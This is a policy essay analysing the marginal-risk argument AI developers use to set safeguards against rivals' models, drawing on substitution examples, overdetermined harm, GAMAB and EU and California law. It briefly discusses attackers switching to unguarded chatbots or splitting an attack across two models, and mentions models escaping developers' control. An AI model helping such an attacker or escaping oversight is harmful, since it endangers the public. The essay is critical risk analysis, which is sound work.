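The first two conditions are about substitution. Suppose 100 people want a chatbot's help with an attack. Thirty of them use a little-known model without safeguards, and 70 use a famous one whose safeguards block such help. If 20 of the 70 find the little-known model and switch, 50 people get help. If the famous model's company then removes its safeguards because "they could get it anyway", all 100 get help. That argument would be right only if all 70 would have switched.

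The third condition can fail even if everyone knows about both models. Suppose an attack has two parts. One model gives an attacker an 80% chance of completing the first part and a 10% chance of completing the second, and the other model gives the reverse chances. An attacker who uses only one model has an 8% chance of completing both parts, but an attacker who uses each model for the part it does best has a 64% chance. A company that compared the models' total scores would find them equal and wrongly conclude that the second model adds nothing.

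Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. These are their judgements, since there is little data on how criminals choose chatbots. The first two conditions probably nearly hold for a skilled and patient group, which would look for the least protected model before it began. They are much less plausible for someone who asks whichever chatbot is already on his phone.

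The argument doesn't work for most accidents. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice and a second company lowers its standards to match, more people get bad advice. The risks of models escaping their developers' control also add up, like the risks of accidents at separate laboratories.

### Harm with more than one cause

The marginal-uplift test can also go wrong even when every company calculates correctly. Suppose three developers are trying to build a very powerful AI system, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding. The first system built has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, its developer uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. These numbers only illustrate the problem and are far too simple to be a forecast.

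| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer can correctly say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points. But the developers are identical, so each can call itself the third. If all three do, their shares add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total, and no developer's assessment includes the remaining 80.64 points.

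Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when several causes would each have been enough to bring it about. If a developer's share is the risk it adds to the risk from the others, the shares sum to only slightly less than the total when each risk is small and independent. For example, if each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2.97% and the shares sum to 2.94 percentage points. The test undercounts the total risk most when that risk is highest.

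Measuring marginal risk can also undercount small risks that have a common cause. Suppose three developers use the same training method, and there is a 10% chance that the method has a flaw that would lead any one of them to cause a disaster. The total risk is 10%, but removing one developer would not reduce it because the other two would still use the method. All three can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. AI companies do use similar methods, so this problem could matter in practice.

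Courts have faced this problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each company can argue that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine. If courts accepted that argument, all five would escape liability for a disease they caused together. Some legal systems therefore drop the but-for test in such cases and hold each company liable for failing to protect the worker.

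Meta's definition of a critical model has the weakness that those courts tried to avoid. Taken literally, if two companies each release a model that could enable the same attack, neither model is critical, because the attack would still occur if either one were unavailable. This matters more for Meta than for most companies because it has published model weights that it can't recall. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

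The law could also count against a company that lowers its safeguards. Adopting a safeguard shows that the company knew about the danger, so it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. But the comparison with asbestos is imperfect. The worker breathed dust in all five mines, whereas an attacker may have used only one chatbot, in which case the other companies did nothing to cause that attack.

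In the example with three developers, a single developer can lower the risk by 2.88 points by stopping, while a government that could stop all three can lower it by 89.28 points. Each figure is correct for the decision it informs, but an official who used the developers' assessments to judge whether a law was worthwhile would count less than a tenth of the risk the law could prevent.

### Whether it helps to stop alone

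Judging by the developer's number, a developer seems to achieve very little by stopping alone. Anthropic goes further in its current policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

This could be true if one of the three developers in the example were much more careful than the others. Suppose its system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, each of the others' systems still has a 90% chance, and all three developers are equally likely to finish first. The total risk is then 69.4%. If the careful developer leaves, the total rises to 86.4%, so that developer's marginal risk is negative.

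This result assumes that the developer is as careful as it thinks it is and that its departure doesn't slow the others down. If the other two were racing partly to beat it, and each had only a 50% chance of succeeding without it, the total would be 67.5%, slightly lower than if it had stayed. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, concedes a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks a leading company has more power to raise safety standards, but he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

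He also argues that a company can change its rivals' behaviour by example. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, so it isn't strong evidence. But a marginal calculation that treats rivals' behaviour as fixed leaves out any such influence. Anthropic's definition of a marginal-risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Some of those risks may be avoidable if the other companies respond to what Anthropic does.

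Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down, and Anthropic has taken a step toward that without waiting for others. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing releases is a smaller step than pausing development, because a company can keep building models it doesn't sell. It does limit misuse by outsiders, and if rivals follow, it will have reduced the risk by more than Anthropic's own share. If rivals take Anthropic's customers instead, the argument against stopping alone will look stronger.

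Amodei's essay also proposes a law that would limit the pace for every company. Such a law would remove the excuse that others will go ahead anyway, at least for the companies it covers.

### The rule for trains

GAMAB, the European rule that a new transport system must be no more dangerous than existing ones, works differently from a competitor clause. If ten generations of trains each only just met that rule, the tenth would be as safe as the first. But if ten successive AI models each added the full 10% that a limit allowed to the risk of the model before, the risk would end up 2.6 times as high as at the start.

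GAMAB also requires a train maker to match the good systems already running, whereas a competitor clause lets an AI company lower its safeguards towards those of its most careless rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They do know of similar reasoning in one field, virus research, where people sometimes argue that another laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories work under strict oversight, which AI companies mostly do not.

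The train rule would be hard to apply to AI without changes. A new train does the same job as an old one, so engineers can compare accidents per journey. A new AI model can usually do things that no earlier model could, some of them dangerous. A company could still follow the rule if better safeguards made up for the new abilities. If a model is twice as useful to an attacker but its safeguards let through half as many attackers, the risk is unchanged. But the company would need to measure both reliably. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of scientific consensus about the risks of advanced AI.

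GAMAB also doesn't limit total harm. If people make twice as many journeys on equally safe trains, about twice as many die. The number of AI users has grown very quickly, so a rule that limits only the risk of each use could allow a large increase in harm.

### What the laws count as the baseline

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats theft differently from misuse. The version published in July 2025 commits signatories to protecting their models from theft, but exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already available for download. The exemption makes sense because thieves gain little by stealing a model when they can download a better one, though a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at one dangerous task.

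Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use a competitor's model as the baseline for safeguards against misuse and accidents. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code, so the ambiguity is probably in the Code itself.

The Code also lets a company skip some steps, such as outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This resembles the train rule. The company has to know the reference model well and have no good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable, so a reckless rival's model would be a poor choice of reference.

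California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Its definition of those risks excludes information from a model if the public can get it in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large, general-purpose AI model.

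That wording gives the law a pre-AI baseline. A developer can defend a model's answer by showing that the information is in a textbook, but not by showing that another company's chatbot provides it, so the baseline doesn't move each time a rival releases a model. The words "substantially similar form" also limit this defense. If a model turns facts scattered across fifty obscure papers into clear instructions, the developer would have difficulty arguing that the public already had them in that form. Judge Warren faced much the same question about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979.

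SB 53 also avoids much of the problem of overdetermined harm. Its test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model can contribute materially to an attack even if another model would have done just as well, though the same model might not be critical by Meta's definition.

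But the law does not set a maximum risk, and it largely holds companies to plans they write themselves. If a company's plan lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, the company could probably do so without breaking the law. Companies can also keep their legal documents separate from their main policies. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, while its older framework remained the foundation of its safety work. Anthropic also handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A company could therefore compare the same model with one baseline for the regulator and another for its own decision.

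Even the baseline in SB 53 may shift over time. If someone posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on an ordinary website, a court would have to decide whether the website counts as a source other than a foundation model. If it does, the baseline will slowly grow to include what AI models have already revealed, and each leaked answer will make the next one matter less under the law.
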